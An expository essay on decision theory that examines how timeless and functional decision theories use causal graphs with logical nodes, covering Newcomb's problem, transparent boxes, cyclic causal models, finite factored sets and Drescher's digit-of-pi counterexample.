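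The $501,000 she calculates by intervening is the wrong forecast of her own winnings, since people who two-box in this problem average $11,000. She can reply that she doesn't use it as a forecast. After deciding, she can treat her decision as evidence and correctly expect box B to be empty, while still holding that two-boxing was worth an extra $1,000.

An evidential decision theorist calculates the same $990,000 and $11,000 as the timeless agent, but the two disagree about chewing gum. The gene for throat abscesses isn't downstream of anyone's decision procedure, so when the timeless agent sets her output to "chew", the probability that she has the gene stays the same, and she gets the small benefit of the gum.

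### Mechanised causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) restates all this more formally. A mechanised causal graph pairs every ordinary variable with a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its parents. The mechanism of an agent's act is her decision rule. In the paper's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from her rule to her act and to the mechanism behind the prediction, and from that mechanism to the prediction.

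The three main theories then differ in how they calculate expected payoff, written E[payoff]:

- evidential: E[payoff | act = a]
- causal: E[payoff | do(act = a)]
- functional: E[payoff | do(rule = r)]

Conditioning on the act gives information about the rule and so about the prediction. Intervening on the act cuts its link to the rule, so the prediction stays put. Intervening on the rule changes both the act and the prediction. (Evidential and causal agents also condition on whatever they have observed, but in the standard problem the agent sees nothing that bears on the forecast.)

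MacDermott and colleagues separate two changes that functional decision theory makes at once. The first is to choose a rule instead of an act, without conditioning on observations. They find that this is enough for one-boxing, even if every arrow in the graph represents physical causation. The second is to use logical causation, which matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. If intervening on an agent's rule means changing what her own copy of the code physically compiles into, her twin is unaffected and she should defect. If it means changing how that code compiles everywhere, her twin's rule changes too and she should cooperate.

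It is hard to find out what such an intervention would do. A causal decision theorist could in principle find agents similar to herself, assign their acts at random in a way that the predictor couldn't foresee, and record what they win. Someone studying the physical effects of a decision rule could assign rules at random. An evidential decision theorist only needs to observe what happens to people who make different choices. But nobody can randomly assign results to 123 × 456, or make a piece of source code compile differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that functional decision theorists can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn the probabilities she needs. They think this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality, which doesn't exist.

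MacDermott and colleagues also suggest a way to do without logical nodes. An agent could choose the decision rule that would be the best news, without conditioning on her observations. This requires only ordinary correlations, and she would still one-box and cooperate with her twin. They think this approach differs from functional decision theory only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as a smoking version of the gum problem. If they are right, logical nodes make little difference to what an agent should do, though the nodes may still explain why she should do it.

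### Can variables in a causal graph be logically related?

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, hold that different variables in a causal model shouldn't stand for logically related events. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. If a model has one variable for whether she says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly, it allows a nonsensical intervention that makes her say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". The philosopher David Lewis had already ruled out such pairs in his own theory of causation, to avoid counting her saying "hello" as a cause of her saying it loudly. Halpern and Hitchcock's point about interventions is a clearer reason for the rule.

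Some logical nodes pass this test. Separate nodes for 123 × 456 and 456 × 123 would fail it, but this problem doesn't arise because equivalent computations share a node. The product and a calculator's display of it can safely have separate nodes, since a faulty calculator can show 56,086 when the product is 56,088.

Computations that are related but not equivalent are harder to deal with. The product 123 × 457 is always 123 more than 123 × 456, so if one node is set to 56,088, the other should be 56,211. An analyst who has noticed this relationship can keep one node and calculate the other value from it. But someone who is uncertain about mathematics won't have noticed every such relationship, so she can't be sure that her graph accounts for them all.

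Even a single logical node allows impossible interventions, such as setting the product of 123 and 456 to 56,086. A defender can say that the graph represents the uncertainty of somebody who doesn't know which of the two answers is impossible. This is a good defence of using the node to draw inferences, as with the calculators. It works less well for interventions, because the agent then needs to know what else would be true if the product were 56,086, which is the problem of logical counterfactuals. Halpern and Hitchcock allow modellers a lot of freedom in choosing variables, but only because the world then determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. Nobody has explained how the world would do that for a logical node.

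### Which way should arrows between mathematical facts point?

If two related logical facts must both be in the graph, the analyst also has to decide how to connect them. With physical variables, she can usually rely on causes coming before effects, but mathematical facts have no such order. A student can find 123 × 457 by adding 123 to 123 × 456, or find 123 × 456 by subtracting 123 from 123 × 457.

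Probabilities don't settle the direction either. A chain of arrows from a to b to c fits the same joint probabilities as a chain from c to b to a. So even if logical induction gave her good probabilities for every combination of mathematical claims, she still wouldn't know which way to draw the arrows. For physical variables, an experiment can distinguish the two chains.

The direction of the arrow can determine what an agent should do. Suppose the predictor ran a simplified version of her decision procedure, which gives the same answer as the full version 90% of the time. If the arrow runs from the full version to the simplified one, she expects $900,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing. If the arrow runs the other way, or if both versions depend on some third mathematical fact, they still agree 90% of the time, but setting her own output doesn't change the forecast, so she should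 two-box and take the extra $1,000.

One response is to draw arrows only from logical nodes to physical variables and never between logical nodes. This works for exact copies, but it leaves out predictors that use rough models, which are the more plausible kind. Another is to choose the direction of the arrow by convention. MacDermott and colleagues model two agents with identical source code from one agent's point of view, so they draw an arrow from her rule to her twin's. The twin would draw it the other way round, and they mention that one could instead draw arrows both ways, which would create a loop. The convention is harmless when the two rules must be identical, but when they only tend to agree, it assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

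### Predictors who sort people into categories

In the worked example above, the predictor ran the agent's own decision procedure. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that any predictor that could exist today would instead sort people into categories and record how often each category one-boxes.

One of his examples divides people into two categories. The larger contains 80% of people, of whom 5% one-box, and the smaller contains the other 20%, of whom 55% one-box. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. These forecasts are right for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. As long as the agent doesn't know too much about her own category and how the predictor treats it, her choice is evidence about what is in box B. An evidential decision theorist then expects $770,000 from one-boxing and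 $231,000 from two-boxing.

Neal thinks she should take both boxes anyway. Many influences, such as upbringing, religion or the books available in her town, could link her choice to those of the people the predictor studied. He argues that if she knew exactly which influences were involved, two-boxing would clearly be right, just as chewing gum is right for someone who knows about the gene. Since this holds for every possible set of influences, two-boxing should also be right when she doesn't know which set is real.

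Neal's argument is about causal and evidential decision theory, but it can easily be restated with logical nodes. The forecast depends on the agent's category and on what other people did, and neither depends on the output of her decision procedure. The graph therefore has no arrow from that output to the forecast, so a timeless agent should two-box as well. A commenter on *Decision theory* made a similar point in 2009 about a predictor who looks only at the colour of a dot on each person's forehead. This doesn't refute timeless decision theory, but it means that an agent needs to know how the predictor works before she can infer from its 99% accuracy that one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000.

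A one-boxer could reply that people in the same category often reason alike, so their choices and hers may come from related computations. Neal describes a variant that makes this reply harder to defend. The predictor makes a single forecast for the entire population, based on what most people do, and the participants know only that the split is 80 to 20 one way or the other. A typical participant who one-boxes should then be 80% confident that box B is full. But either everyone's box B is full or nobody's is, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Since the population is split, its members can't all be running the same computation on the same input. The one-boxer therefore needs an arrow between computations that are merely similar, and there is no rule for drawing one.

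Neal does recommend one-boxing if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in detail, which he considers the only way to be almost perfectly accurate. His reasoning uses only physical causes. The agent can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation, so she gives each a probability of one half. If she is the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. If she is real, it costs $1,000. The expected gain is

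0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

So causal decision theorists can one-box in the case where the arrow from the output is easiest to justify, but only if the simulation is conscious and cares about what the real participant gets. If the simulation had no experiences, the agent would know that she wasn't the simulation, and Neal would treat the case like prediction by category. A timeless agent would one-box either way, because the simulation computes the same output whether or not it is conscious.

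The strength of the arrow matters as well as its existence. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) draws a physical arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. He defines Δ as the amount by which the probability of a "two-box" forecast would rise if somebody switched the agent from evidential to causal decision theory. The causal theory does better only if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 here. Δ would be 0 for a predictor who looks only at age, sex and education, but it might be large for one who measures brain activity.

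Sjölander's threshold also applies to a timeless agent if Δ is the difference that her output makes to the forecast. One-boxing then gains her Δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Suppose she faces a predictor with a 77% success rate, and thinks it 99% likely that the forecasts come from categories and 1% likely that they come from an error-prone run of her own decision procedure. Δ is 0 in the first case and 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 in the second, so it averages 0.0054, and one-boxing gains her an average of $4,400. She would have to be more than about 99.8% sure that the arrow is absent for two-boxing to be the better choice. Neal sets this doubt aside by assuming that she has reliable knowledge of the predictor's method.

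## Checking whether the graph contains a loop

An agent can compare actions by intervening on a logical node only if the arrows in her causal graph don't form a loop. One reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* suspected that physical and logical arrows could together form a loop, and others gave reasons to doubt it.

One reply pointed out that if arrows mean implication, a circle from A to B to C and back to A makes the three statements equivalent, so they collapse into a single node. Another said that logical nodes can point to physical ones but never the reverse, and that it makes no sense to describe an arrow from a logical node as pointing backwards in time, because logical nodes are timeless. A third comment raised the same point about physical arrows, but as a question.

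The reply about implication doesn't cover every circle. Let A be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" and B "the 87,654th digit of pi is odd". Anyone who knows A and "A implies B" can infer B, and anyone who knows B can infer "A implies B", since in classical logic anything implies a true statement. If the analyst draws an arrow for every such inference, B and "A implies B" form a circle. She can't merge them because they aren't equivalent. When both digits are even, "A implies B" is true but B is false. She can avoid the circle by leaving most inferences out of the graph and ordering the few computations the problem needs. That order may be arbitrary, as with 123 × 456 and 123 × 457.

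### The argument against mixed loops

The replies suggest an argument with three premises:

1. No loop consists only of physical variables, because causes come before their effects.
2. No loop consists only of logical nodes, because equivalent computations share a node and the analyst has put the others in order.
3. No arrow runs from a physical variable to a logical node, because nothing that happens in the world can change the result of a fixed computation on a fixed input.

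A loop that contains both physical variables and logical nodes must include a step from a physical variable to a logical node, which premise 3 rules out. Any other loop is entirely physical or entirely logical, and premises 1 and 2 rule those out. The argument is valid, so anyone who finds a loop in a decision problem has to reject a premise or redraw the graph.

The commenters asserted premise 3 without defending it, and in some everyday cases a physical event does seem to affect a logical fact.

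### Learning, selecting and changing a logical fact

Suppose a student doesn't know whether a certain digit of pi is odd, and a reference book that is right 99% of the time lists it as odd. Her probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99. She has learned about a logical fact from a physical page, but the arrow in the graph runs from the digit to the page, and she is reasoning backwards along it. Intervening on the page shows the arrow's direction. If a vandal prints "odd" there whatever the digit is, and she knows this, her probability stays at 0.5. Similarly, a mathematician who announces a theorem can change what everyone believes about it but can't make it true.

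Suppose a switch on a calculator selects either 123 × 456 or 123 × 457. Flipping it changes the display from 56,088 to 56,211. The correct graph has a logical node for each product, with arrows to the display from both nodes and from the switch. Flipping the switch changes which product appears but doesn't change either product. The natural-looking arrow from the switch to "the result of the calculation" is a mistake because that phrase doesn't refer to a single computation.

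Decision problems often refer to "the output of her decision procedure", which is a mistake because a procedure has no single output until someone specifies the input. Suppose an agent looks into a box before choosing. One logical node stands for what her procedure outputs on seeing a full box, and another for what it outputs on seeing an empty one. The contents of the box determine which of these outputs she acts on, so the arrow from the box runs to her act. Treating the two outputs as one makes it seem that the arrow should run to the output instead, since what she sees is an input to the procedure.

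| Physical event | What it alters | Correct arrow |
|---|---|---|
| A student reads a digit of pi | Her beliefs about the digit | From the digit to the page |
| Someone flips the calculator's switch | Which product appears | From the switch to the display |
| An agent sees that a box is full | Which of her possible responses she carries out | From the box to her act |

The analyst can also combine these nodes into a single one for the agent's policy, whose value is the whole table of her responses. This table can be very large, since twenty yes-or-no observations give 1,048,576 possible inputs. To avoid it, an analyst might draw one node for the agent's choice, with an arrow into it from whatever she sees, but this can create a loop that the problem itself doesn't contain.

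Premise 3 holds in all three cases. A harder test is a case where one observation depends on both the agent's choice and another unknown mathematical fact.

### Four policies for two transparent boxes

Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent, involves no unknown mathematical fact apart from the agent's own choice. Suppose that box B is full exactly if she in fact takes only box B. Two equations then describe the problem:

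act = her policy's response to the contents of box B

contents of box B = full if she takes only box B, and empty otherwise

A possible outcome must satisfy both equations at once, which makes it a fixed point. If her policy is always to one-box, she takes only box B, so the only fixed point is box B being full. If she always two-boxes, the only fixed point is box B being empty.

If she one-boxes only when box B is full, there are two fixed points. She may see a full box and one-box, or see an empty box and two-box, and the problem doesn't determine which. If she one-boxes only when box B is empty, there is no fixed point. A full box would lead her to two-box, so it should have been empty, and an empty box would lead her to one-box, so it should have been full.

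An agent can follow the last policy, one-boxing only on seeing an empty box, but no predictor can follow the stated rule with her. *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument* (Ismael 2003) discusses a similar case devised by the philosopher John Earman. A rocket fires a probe into the past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if a sensor detects the returning probe. If everything works, the rocket fires if and only if it doesn't fire. Ismael argues that this isn't a contradiction, because firing leads to not firing only if the machinery works, so some part of the machinery fails at every attempt.

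*Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman 1999) argues that having two fixed points is also a problem. Gaifman imagines a man called Adam who can take one box for $10 or two for $20, and who will get a further $100 if he chooses irrationally. Whichever option Adam takes to earn the bonus becomes the rational one, so he doesn't earn it. Gaifman compares this to the sentence "this sentence is false". If the bonus instead rewards a rational choice, Adam can take both boxes and collect it, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to take both. For example, he shouldn't pay someone $11 to open the second box, since that would be irrational and he would lose the bonus. This case resembles "this sentence is true", which produces no contradiction but has nothing outside itself to make it true or false. Gaifman concludes that Adam should leave both bonus conditions out of his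 deliberation, and proposes a general principle that rational choice must be acyclic.

The loop in the transparent-box problem remains even if the analyst gives the agent's two possible responses separate logical nodes. The contents of the box still affect her act, and her act still determines the contents. Both arrows are physical, so the problem violates premise 1 but not premise 3. A predictor who fills the box at noon can't use what she actually does at one o'clock, so he has to use something already settled, such as how her decision procedure responds to a given input.

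So change the rule: box B is full if the agent *would* one-box on seeing it full. Her policy now has one arrow to the box and another to her act, and the box has an arrow to her act. No arrow leads back to the policy, so the loop is gone, and every policy has exactly one outcome. A predictor could equally well use her response to an empty box, and this would remove the loop too. Her winnings under the three rules are:

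| Policy | Full if she in fact one-boxes | Full if she would one-box on seeing it full | Full if she would one-box on seeing it empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if empty | No possible outcome | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The two loop-free rules reward different policies. An agent who one-boxes only on seeing an empty box gets nothing if the predictor considers her response to a full box, and gets everything if he considers her response to an empty one. Knowing that the predictor is always right doesn't settle which rule he uses, so an analyst who removes the loop has to find that out.

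### What a model with real loops needs

Models with loops are common outside decision theory. For example, blood glucose affects insulin, and insulin affects glucose. *Cyclic Causal Structures*, a draft textbook chapter, describes the usual approach of requiring all the equations to hold at once and treating the solution as the state the system settles into. A decision theorist could try to keep the loop in the transparent-box problem and solve it the same way, but her graph would have to meet several conditions that graphs without loops meet automatically.

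First, the equations need exactly one solution, and they must still have one after an intervention. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example with three variables. Leaving out the chance terms, it is

x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₁ + x₃, x₃ = −x₁.

The only solution sets all three variables to 0. If someone intervenes to set x₃ to 1, x₂ must both equal x₁ and exceed it by 1, so the equations have no solution. Also setting x₂ to 1 makes them solvable again. An agent who compares policies risks making her equations unsolvable each time she imagines a different policy. If they have no solution under a policy, its expected payoff is undefined and her formula can't rank it.

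Weak feedback avoids the problem. If x = 1 + y/2 and y = x/2, repeated substitution always approaches x = 4/3 and y = 2/3, because each trip around the loop shrinks any error to a quarter of its size. Logical induction uses a related idea, since traders' orders in its market must change gradually with prices. But an agent that looks into a transparent box gets a yes-or-no answer, and its response can reverse when that answer changes.

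The second condition is a clear meaning for "intervention". Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, uses the example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Once the water level has settled, three equations hold:

outflow = inflow

outflow = drain area × √pressure

pressure = gravity × depth

In units where gravity and the drain area are both 1, an inflow of 2 gives a pressure of 4 and a depth of 4. Suppose somebody now keeps the depth at 9. If she constantly adds water from a bucket, she overrides the first equation, and the outflow rises to 3. If she narrows the drain instead, she overrides the second equation, and the outflow stays at 2. "Set the depth to 9" could therefore mean more than one intervention. Mooij's solution is to specify both the variable that the intervention sets and the equation it replaces.

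The loop in the transparent-box problem has the same ambiguity. Suppose we set box B to "full" for the agent who one-boxes only if it is empty. If this setting replaces the predictor's rule, she sees the money, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. If it replaces her policy, the predictor's rule still holds, so she must take only box B and leaves with $1,000,000.

The decision theorist can't simply add randomness to the loop either. Suppose the predictor breaks his rule 1% of the time, whatever policy the agent follows. He has to break it every time if she one-boxes only when box B is empty, and he can't break it at all if she one-boxes only when box B is full. Neither policy is compatible with a 1% error rate.

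Poole and Crowley, in *Cyclic Causal Models with Discrete Variables* (2013), prove a general version of this. Take two yes-or-no variables, each of which responds to the other with some randomness. If the random terms are independent and none of the probabilities is 0 or 1, the first variable will sometimes copy the second while the second takes the opposite of the first. No pair of values then satisfies both equations, so an impossible case has positive probability. They list three ways to avoid this: ban loops, let the random terms depend on each other, or interpret the loop differently.

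They prefer to reinterpret it. In their version, the variables update in turn, over and over, and the model gives the long-run frequency of each combination. These frequencies can depend on the order of updating. The probabilities in one of their examples happen to fit an unreliable version of the agent who one-boxes only if box B is empty. She follows this policy 90% of the time, and box B matches her act 90% of the time. If the box updates last in each round, it matches her act in 90% of rounds. If she updates last, it matches in only 10%. Poole and Crowley add a third variable, which works like a lamp that indicates matches with 90% reliability. The lamp is on 82% of the time when the box updates last and 18% when she does. Her average winnings are $500,500 under both orders, because box B is full half the time, but anyone betting on the lamp would need to know the order, which the loop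 doesn't specify.

Screening off also fails. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent one-boxes only if box B is full or only if it is empty. The equations have a solution only if the predictor follows his rule after one result of the toss and breaks it after the other. His error is then perfectly correlated with the coin, although the graph has no arrow between them and no common cause of both. Cozman, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with Cycles in Graph-Based Probabilistic Models*, study how such independence rules fail in models with loops, and connect the failure to imprecise probabilities under intervention. An imprecise probability is a range instead of a single number. For example, if the agent one-boxes only if box B is full, any probability from 0 to 1 that the box is full fits the equations.

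Patrick Forré and Mooij proposed a replacement for the ordinary screening-off rule in 2017. It treats all the variables in a loop as a unit, so conditioning on one of them blocks a path only where the path leaves the loop. Mooij has now extended the rule to variables that fully determine one another, as mathematical facts often do. His results assume that each group of equations that must be solved together has exactly one solution, a condition that the two policies that cause trouble in the transparent-box problem don't meet.

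Many physical loops disappear when each variable refers to a specific time. Glucose now affects insulin a few minutes later, which affects glucose after that, so no arrow points back to an earlier time. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* takes a related approach by reading the equations as processes in time, so it doesn't need to ban loops. If the predictor set the contents of box B each day based on what the agent did the day before, an agent who one-boxes only if the box is empty would find it full and empty on alternate days. This differs from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the box only once.

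### Putting the abstract version first

Scott Garrabrant, who helped develop logical induction, thinks that redrawing graphs to avoid loops may miss something. *Saving Time*, his 2021 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with Newcomb's problem, where an agent's choice seems to come before the filling of the box, although physically it comes after. Someone who simulated every atom would have good reason to put the filling first. But those atoms also make up the agent, and she shouldn't decide as if she had no influence over the box.

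Garrabrant agrees that there are several kinds of "before", each suited to a different purpose, but he doesn't think this solves the whole problem. His main example is a pair of programs that cooperate because each can prove that the other will. Each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's, and he can't tell which should come first. He considers the loop an important part of the structure here. Ordinary deliberation also seems circular to him, because an agent chooses an action for its consequences, which come later.

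He hopes to remove such loops by separating abstract versions of events from detailed ones, so that an apparent loop becomes a sequence containing two versions of the same event. In deliberation, an abstract model of the consequences comes before the action, and the actual consequences come after it. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the action comes before the box is filled, and the action in its full physical detail comes after.

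Garrabrant finds that Pearl's graphs can't easily represent this. Suppose the detailed variable records every movement of the agent's hand and the abstract one records only whether she one-boxes. The detailed variable fully determines the abstract one, and Pearl's methods for inferring causes from data work poorly with variables that determine each other. An arrow that follows this dependence also points the wrong way, from the detailed variable to the abstract one. The analyst could reverse the arrow, but she could then add a second copy of the abstract variable after the detailed one, and Garrabrant sees nothing in the graph to stop her from swapping the two copies.

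Timeless decision theory already handles Newcomb's problem by making the output of the agent's decision procedure a common parent of the forecast and the act. This output differs from a summary of her movements because her body might fail to carry it out. Garrabrant's proposal would add most where no shared computation can serve as the parent.

### How far finite factored sets go

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines "before" without using arrows. It starts with a finite set of possible worlds. A variable sorts these worlds into groups, and a factorization is a set of variables, called factors, where each combination of values picks out exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. X comes before Y if Y's history contains all of X's history, and strictly before if Y's history also contains at least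 one other factor.

For example, describe the original Newcomb's problem with three yes-or-no factors: whether the agent one-boxes, whether the predictor errs, and whether she uses her left hand. This gives eight worlds and the following histories:

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Whether she one-boxes | Choice |
| What is in box B | Choice, error |
| Everything that happens, in full detail | Choice, error, hand |

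Her choice comes strictly before the contents of box B, which come strictly before the detailed event. This is the order Garrabrant wanted. An abstract version of an event can never come strictly after the detailed version, because any factors that determine the detailed version also determine the abstract one. Swapping copies is no longer a problem, because two variables that sort the worlds in the same way are the same variable. Loops can't occur either, because if X comes before Y and Y before X, they have the same history and count as simultaneous.

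But the order depends on the factors. The same eight worlds can also be factored into what is in box B, whether the predictor errs, and which hand she uses. Her choice is then determined by the contents and the error, so the contents come strictly before the choice. Statistics can sometimes settle which description is right, because the factors have to be independent. Suppose that 70% of people one-box and that the predictor's errors are independent of their choices. Box B is then full 70% of the time when he is right and 30% of the time when he errs, so the contents and the error aren't independent and can't both be factors. If exactly half of people one-box, the contents and the error are independent, and both descriptions fit.

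Garrabrant says only that factored sets "possibly" provide the tools to straighten out causal loops, and warns that his discussion is speculative. He considers the theory "still far from ready" for using the probabilities that logical induction assigns to infer which logical facts come before others. Two fair coins illustrate one obstacle. The first coin is independent of the second, and also of whether the two match, but those two facts together determine it. In a factored set, a variable that is independent of each of two others because it shares no history with them must also be independent of the pair. Garrabrant expects logical induction to produce patterns like the one with the coins often, so the method would need a way to handle them.

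He also uses factored sets to define when an agent observes an event, meaning that she can safely treat it as given. Her choice must have no effect on whether the event happens, and if it doesn't happen, her choice must make no difference to anything she cares about. An agent who sees a full box in the transparent-box problem doesn't observe in this sense that it is full. She fails the first condition, because whether the box is full depends on her choice.

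## When an observation depends on both your choice and an unknown mathematical fact

A causal graph without loops can still contain a wrong arrow between two logical nodes. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (Drescher 2010) describes a case where such an arrow makes an agent act as if she could choose a digit of pi.

The case grew out of a question that Drescher put to Yudkowsky. When a timeless agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure, she must also change every computation that depends on it, so the theory needs a test for dependence. Yudkowsky proposed that computation P depends on computation Q if supposing that Q has a particular output lets the agent infer something new about P's output. In the clearest cases, she can infer P's exact output from each possible output of Q. By this test, 123 × 457 depends on 123 × 456, since anyone who has one product can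 work out the other.

### How an agent seems to choose a digit of pi

Drescher's example uses two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Whether box B holds $1,000,000 depends on two computations:

- D is true if an infallible simulation shows the agent taking only box B when she sees it full.
- E is true if the ith digit of pi is zero. The predictor picks a huge number i at random and tells her what it is, but she can't compute the digit, so she gives E a probability of 0.1.

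The predictor fills box B if exactly one of D and E is true, and otherwise leaves it empty. Since D concerns only her response to a full box, every policy has exactly one outcome for each value of the digit.

She looks and sees the $1,000,000. Let C be the output of her decision procedure on seeing a full box. She reasons as follows:

1. Box B is full, so exactly one of D and E is true.
2. The simulation is infallible, so D is true if C is "one-box" and false if C is "two-box".
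3. Suppose C is "one-box". Then D is true, so E is false and the digit isn't zero.
4. Suppose C is "two-box". Then D is false, so E is true and the digit is zero.
5. Each possible output of C tells her exactly what E is, so E depends on C.

Steps 1 to 4 are sound. Step 5 follows from Yudkowsky's definition, under which she must change E whenever she intervenes on C. D and E then switch together, so exactly one of them is always true and box B stays full whatever she does. She expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,001,000 from two-boxing, so she takes both boxes. Drescher also supposes that she strongly wants the digit to be zero, in which case she two-boxes for that reason.

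One reader saw no harm in saying that E depends on C if "depends" only means that one is informative about the other. She pointed out that, in that sense, the acidity of water depends on a litmus test. Drescher answered that in timeless decision theory, dependence also determines what the agent alters when she imagines choosing differently.

The reasoning looks like a mixed loop, since the digit helps determine whether box B is full, and the full box then seems to determine the digit. Another commenter objected that the theory wouldn't follow the arrow from the digit to the box backwards. The reasoning doesn't require this, though, because the definition puts an arrow directly from C to E. The resulting graph has arrows from C to D and E, and from D and E to the box. It has no loop and no arrow from a physical variable to a logical node, so checking for loops doesn't reveal the mistake.

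### What each policy earns

An agent who sees an empty box B has nothing to gain by leaving box A behind, so assume that she takes both boxes in that case. Before she looks, her expected winnings from each response to a full box are:

one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Drescher defends one-boxing by imagining many trials, each with a different person and a different digit. With 1,000 people of each kind, the typical results would be:

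| | Digit is zero | Digit isn't zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who one-box on seeing a full box | 100 find box B empty and get $1,000 | 900 find it full and get $1,000,000 |
| 1,000 people who two-box on seeing a full box | 100 find box B full and get $1,001,000 | 900 find it empty and get $1,000 |

The digit is zero for a tenth of each group, so wanting a zero is no reason to two-box.

A commenter asked why the agent shouldn't two-box, since she has already seen the $1,000,000 and every two-boxer who sees it gets both the extra $1,000 and the zero. This argument can't be made in the ordinary transparent-box problem, because a two-boxer never finds box B full. Drescher replied that if the agent were to two-box, box B would probably have been empty, even though she can see that it's full. One-boxers make the same disputed claim about the ordinary problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz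 rejects it, holding that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, although people who do so usually end up poorer.

But Schwarz's argument does not support step 5. Suppose box A contains an invoice for $1,000 instead of cash, and the agent badly wants the digit of pi to be zero. A causal decision theorist who sees that box B is full takes only box B, but an agent who accepts step 5 takes both boxes and pays $1,000 to try to change the digit. So both sides of the dispute over transparent boxes have a reason to want the definition fixed.

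### Two possible repairs

Yudkowsky agreed that the example showed part of his theory was unfinished, and suggested two ways to finish it. One was to construct a directed graph showing which mathematical facts make others true. In it, D and E would jointly determine whether exactly one of them is true. Changing C would then change D and this combined fact, but not the digit.

He found this intuitive but couldn't justify it. Mathematics fixes D, E and the combined fact, so changing any of them gives an equally impossible world. Any two of them also determine the third, so there is no logical reason to treat the digit as basic and the combined fact as derived. Drescher asked why such a graph would be acyclic if "makes true" just means "implies". He also pointed out that a program able to work out what would follow from a different mathematical fact could solve the whole decision problem. The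 agent could use it to check whether one-boxing would lead to $1,000,000, and wouldn't need the rest of timeless decision theory.

The repair that Yudkowsky preferred treats a finished computation as a physical cause. The agent knows that exactly one of D and E is true only because she looked at a box. Before filling it, the predictor had to run the simulation and compute the digit, so both results had already affected the physical world. Under this rule, she draws the graph with two separate paths to the box:

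C → D → result of the simulation → box B

E → result of the digit calculation → box B

When she intervenes on C, the contents of box B can change, but no arrow leads from those contents to the digit. Timeless decision theory blocks a similar inference. The agent always picks the action with the highest expected payoff, so learning that she picked an action would be evidence that it was the best one. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that she doesn't draw this conclusion when she only supposes an action, because the intervention cuts her output off from the calculation's starting conditions.

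The physical-cause rule holds E fixed while she varies C, but doesn't specify E's probability. If she keeps the 0.1 she started with, she gets the figures of $900,100 and $101,000 and one-boxes. But in Pearl's usual method for counterfactuals, she would first use everything she has observed to revise her beliefs about the variables that the intervention doesn't affect. The full box is evidence about E, and its strength depends on what she expected herself to do. If q was her probability that she would one-box on seeing a full box, then her probability for E after seeing one is

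0.1(1 − q) / (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)).

| Her earlier probability that she would one-box | Probability that the digit is zero, given a full box | Expected payoff of one-boxing | Expected payoff of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | $998,880 | $2,121 |
| 0.5 | 10% | $900,100 | $101,000 |
| 0.01 | 92% | $84,250 | $917,667 |

With this method, she one-boxes if q was above about 10% and otherwise two-boxes. An agent who was almost sure she would two-box takes the full box as a sign that the digit is zero. She then reasons that if she one-boxed, D and E would both be true and box B would be empty, so she two-boxes, as she expected. Her choice no longer seems to affect the digit, but the rule still doesn't determine what she should do. Drescher likewise thought both repairs were too vague to show what the revised theory would recommend.

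In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent must pick red or green after hearing that a simulation of her, given this same information, picked the wrong colour and got shot. If she expects to pick red, she infers that the simulation picked red and that green is right. If she then expects to pick green, she infers that red is right, so no confident expectation confirms itself. Yudkowsky thought this problem had no solution and shouldn't have one. Drescher replied that both colours have the same low value given the available information, so the agent might as well toss a coin.

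### Truthful messages about the agent's choice

Yudkowsky also applied the physical-cause rule to a prisoner's dilemma in which a perfect predictor tells the agent that she and Agent X will make the same choice. If she treats this match as a known logical truth, she will think that X cooperates if she does, and so she cooperates. But X may be just a piece of paper marked "Defect". The predictor could have found the match by simulating her, seeing her defect and comparing the result with the paper.

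Under the rule, the predictor's message has two parents, her simulated choice and the writing on the paper. Intervening on her output changes whether the message is true but doesn't change the paper, so she should defect. But if she had studied her own program and X's and proved, before anyone ran either, that their outputs must match, she could treat X's choice as depending on hers, because her knowledge of the match wouldn't come from a finished run of her own decision.

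Without a restriction like this, a truthful predictor could make her choice seem to control anything. For example, he could tell her that exactly one of "you will cooperate" and "it is raining" is true, and she would think she could stop the rain by cooperating.

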